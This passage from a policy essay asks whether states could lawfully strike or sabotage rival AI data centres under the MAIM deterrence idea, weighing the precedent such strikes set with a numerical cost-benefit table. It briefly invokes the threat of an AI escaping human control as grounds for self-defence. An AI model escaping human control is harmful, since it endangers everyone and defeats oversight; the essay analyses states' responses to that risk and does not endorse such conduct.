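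| Any state | United States or China | An AI that escaped human control would endanger everyone. |

The rule suits the United States badly, because a state that is behind can most easily say that a rival is about to dominate it. While the United States leads, it would have to argue that China might overtake it later, which would extend the rule to projects much further from completion. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. The part of the rule about losing control has no natural limit, since even an ally could invoke it.

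American lawyers could try to narrow the rule, as Western governments did by listing facts particular to Kosovo. They might allow strikes only against fully automated AI research. But Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for this, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies. The lawyers might instead allow strikes only against a state that had refused inspection, but then the United States would have to open its own data centres to Chinese inspectors.

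Supporters of MAIM could accept part of this argument. They want China and the United States to be able to disable each other's AI projects, so the deterrent depends on both having a licence to strike. They do not want everyone to have it. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI chips away from rogue regimes so that decisions stay with "more responsible states". Controlling chips limits who can build dangerous AI, but it does little to limit who can attack a data centre, as Iran has done with drones. A legal right to strike would also extend beyond China and the United States, because the Charter gives every member the same right of self-defence.

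### Missiles and unacknowledged sabotage

A missile strike on a data centre is plainly a use of force, and the attacker could hardly hide it. Its government would have to defend the strike, at least politically, and other states would have a specific act to cite. Sabotage that no government admits to largely avoids both problems.

Corn and Jensen think that most cyber sabotage of AI development would fall below the threshold of force, so a state would not need to plead self-defence. They mainly have tampering with data in mind, and accept that some cyber operations could cross that threshold. Many lawyers say Stuxnet did, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has ever said so.

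An operation that does not amount to force can still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs if it is coercive and concerns matters that the state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that whether an operation broke this rule would depend on its purpose. It might be coercive if the United States wanted to dictate what China did or to deprive it of a protected choice. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and conclude that a carefully designed operation might break no rule.

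Their last conclusion is harder to reach under MAIM, where sabotage is meant to force another government to abandon a policy. That looks much more like coercion than slowing its engineers down does.

Corn and Jensen wrote about American operations against China, but their analysis applies equally with the countries reversed. If covertly damaging a Chinese AI project breaks no rule, then neither does covertly damaging an American one, and Washington would have no legal complaint when it found out. After a missile strike, other states can at least defend the rule against it, but a rival needs no precedent to justify sabotage that everyone already regards as lawful.

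Hendrycks and colleagues say that for deterrence to work, each side's readiness to sabotage the other must be common knowledge. A government that hides its sabotage to avoid setting an example will therefore find it hard to frighten its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja partly resolve this conflict by arguing that a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Even so, somebody has to announce which projects are at risk, and a rival can quote that announcement back at whoever made it.

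In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it cannot identify. Unacknowledged sabotage therefore carries less legal risk than a missile strike and is less likely to bring retaliation, which makes it easier for other states to copy.

Cyberattacks and other sabotage may not remain an option. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to them, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. Governments would then be left with missile strikes, which set the clearest example for rivals to cite.

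### A rough calculation

The place of precedent in such a decision is easier to see in a simple inequality. It is only an illustration, and nobody could measure these quantities. A government should strike only if

**B > C + R + (p₁ − p₀) × L**

- B is the benefit it expects from the strike.
- C is the direct cost, such as lost aircraft and sanctions.
- R is the expected cost of the victim's retaliation.
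- p₀ is the chance that someone later attacks its own data centres if it holds back now, and p₁ is the chance if it strikes.
- L is the loss that such an attack would cause.

The last term is the harm from licensing. It includes only the added chance of later attacks, because a government's example does not cause attacks that would have happened anyway.

Suppose B is 100, C is 20 and R is 50, in any unit. Without the last term, the strike looks worthwhile, since 100 is more than 20 + 50, or 70. Now suppose the strike raises the chance of a later attack from 10 to 30 per cent, and that such an attack would cause a loss of 200. This adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 200, or 40, and the total of 110 exceeds the benefit. The table changes one or two numbers at a time, keeping C and R the same.

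| Situation | Benefit | Added chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Cost of the example | Total cost | Strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 points | 200 | 40 | 110 | No |
| Rivals would probably attack anyway | 100 | 5 points | 200 | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| Government thinks its strike is decisive | 100 | 20 points | 50 | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| Government has few data centres | 100 | 20 points | 20 | 4 | 74 | Yes |
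| Government has very many data centres | 100 | 20 points | 500 | 100 | 170 | No |
| Very many data centres, but it expects to lose control of its future | 1,000 | 20 points | 500 | 100 | 170 | Yes |

In the second row, the government believes that the chance of attack was already 30 per cent and rises only to 35. Jack Goldsmith made a similar argument about a cyberattack on Libya. In the third row, the government believes that it will soon be so far ahead that later attacks can do it little harm. Officials who already want to strike can easily talk themselves into either of these convenient beliefs.

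In the starting case, precedent changes the decision only when the benefit of striking is between 70 and 110. Below 70 the government would refuse to strike whatever example it set, and above 110 it would strike despite the example. Between two nuclear powers, R could run into the thousands on this scale, and the precedent term would hardly matter. Precedent matters most when the victim is weak. An American strike on a data centre in a small country with no nuclear weapons might bring little retaliation, so the example it set for other states could be the strongest reason against it.

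### Who has most to lose

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but many of them are less powerful.

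Other measures put the Chinese share between 5 and 15 per cent. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 China had 15 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and the United States had about three quarters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but this leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up roughly a third of China's total. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's capacity at that time. Some of that capacity is abroad, as it was in Bahrain, so a general licence to strike AI data centres would expose American property well beyond American territory.

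AI data centre capacity is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites account for 44 per cent of the world total, and reports that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the biggest American one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's largest technology companies are spending some $670 billion on such sites this year, about 2 per cent of the country's economy.

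American policy has made it easier for a rival to describe AI data centres as military sites. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, Balents (2026) writes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats computing power as a resource for fighting wars. She notes that northern Virginia has more than 300 data centres a short drive from the Pentagon, and sees no reason why an adversary that strikes data centres abroad would spare those in America.

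On these figures, the United States has the most to lose from a general licence, and so the best reason not to create one. China would lose less in total, but each loss might hurt it more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so it would probably find destroyed chips harder to replace. The licence would be worth most to governments such as Iran and North Korea, which have plenty of missiles or drones to threaten other countries' data centres and few data centres of their own to lose.

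### When a government discounts the example

The opposite argument is that fear of setting an example will not stop a government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent power over it. A government that expects to lose its independence in two years will care little about what other states might do in five. Arnold thinks that a fearful superpower might consider retaliation less harmful than lasting domination by its rival. If it would accept retaliation, which is likely and immediate, it will hardly hold back for fear of imitation, which is uncertain and distant. Obama's decision to continue the Stuxnet attacks, despite his worry about the example they would set, also supports this argument.

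This argument works only if the government is right, or at least confident. The last row of the table gives a benefit of 1,000. If there is only a one in ten chance that the rival is about to gain dominance, and the strike has an even chance of preventing it, the expected benefit falls to 50. That is less than the 70 for direct costs and retaliation, even before counting the example the strike would set.

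There are good reasons to doubt both points. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, or a perfect defence against them. If so, China or the United States could lose the AI race and still be too dangerous to conquer. Mueller answers that leaders act on their beliefs about the technology, whether or not those beliefs are true.

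A strike might also gain little time. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A country whose stock grew at that rate and lost half of it would replace the loss in a little over five months, provided that its suppliers survived and nobody struck again. A delay of a few months is not decisive, and the attacker would still need its own data centres when other states began to use its argument.

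The United States has the most data centres to protect, and so the most reason to worry about setting a precedent for attacking them. While it leads, it also has the least reason to fear domination by another state, which weakens its motive to strike. A state that is far behind has a stronger motive and fewer data centres to lose. The American motive could grow if its lead shrank, and a leader may also attack to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider war to secure the advantages of AI as well as war to deny them to a rival.

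Making data centres more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, would give a rival less to gain from attacking them. It would also reduce L, so the owner would have less reason to worry about the example it sets by striking a rival's data centres.

A mutual promise would not have that drawback. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and the United States and China could make a similar agreement about data centres. Such an agreement would conflict with MAIM, which requires each side to be ready to disable the other's projects. Supporters of MAIM would probably want an exception for a state that had begun an intelligence recursion, and the two governments would then have to agree on who decides when one has begun.
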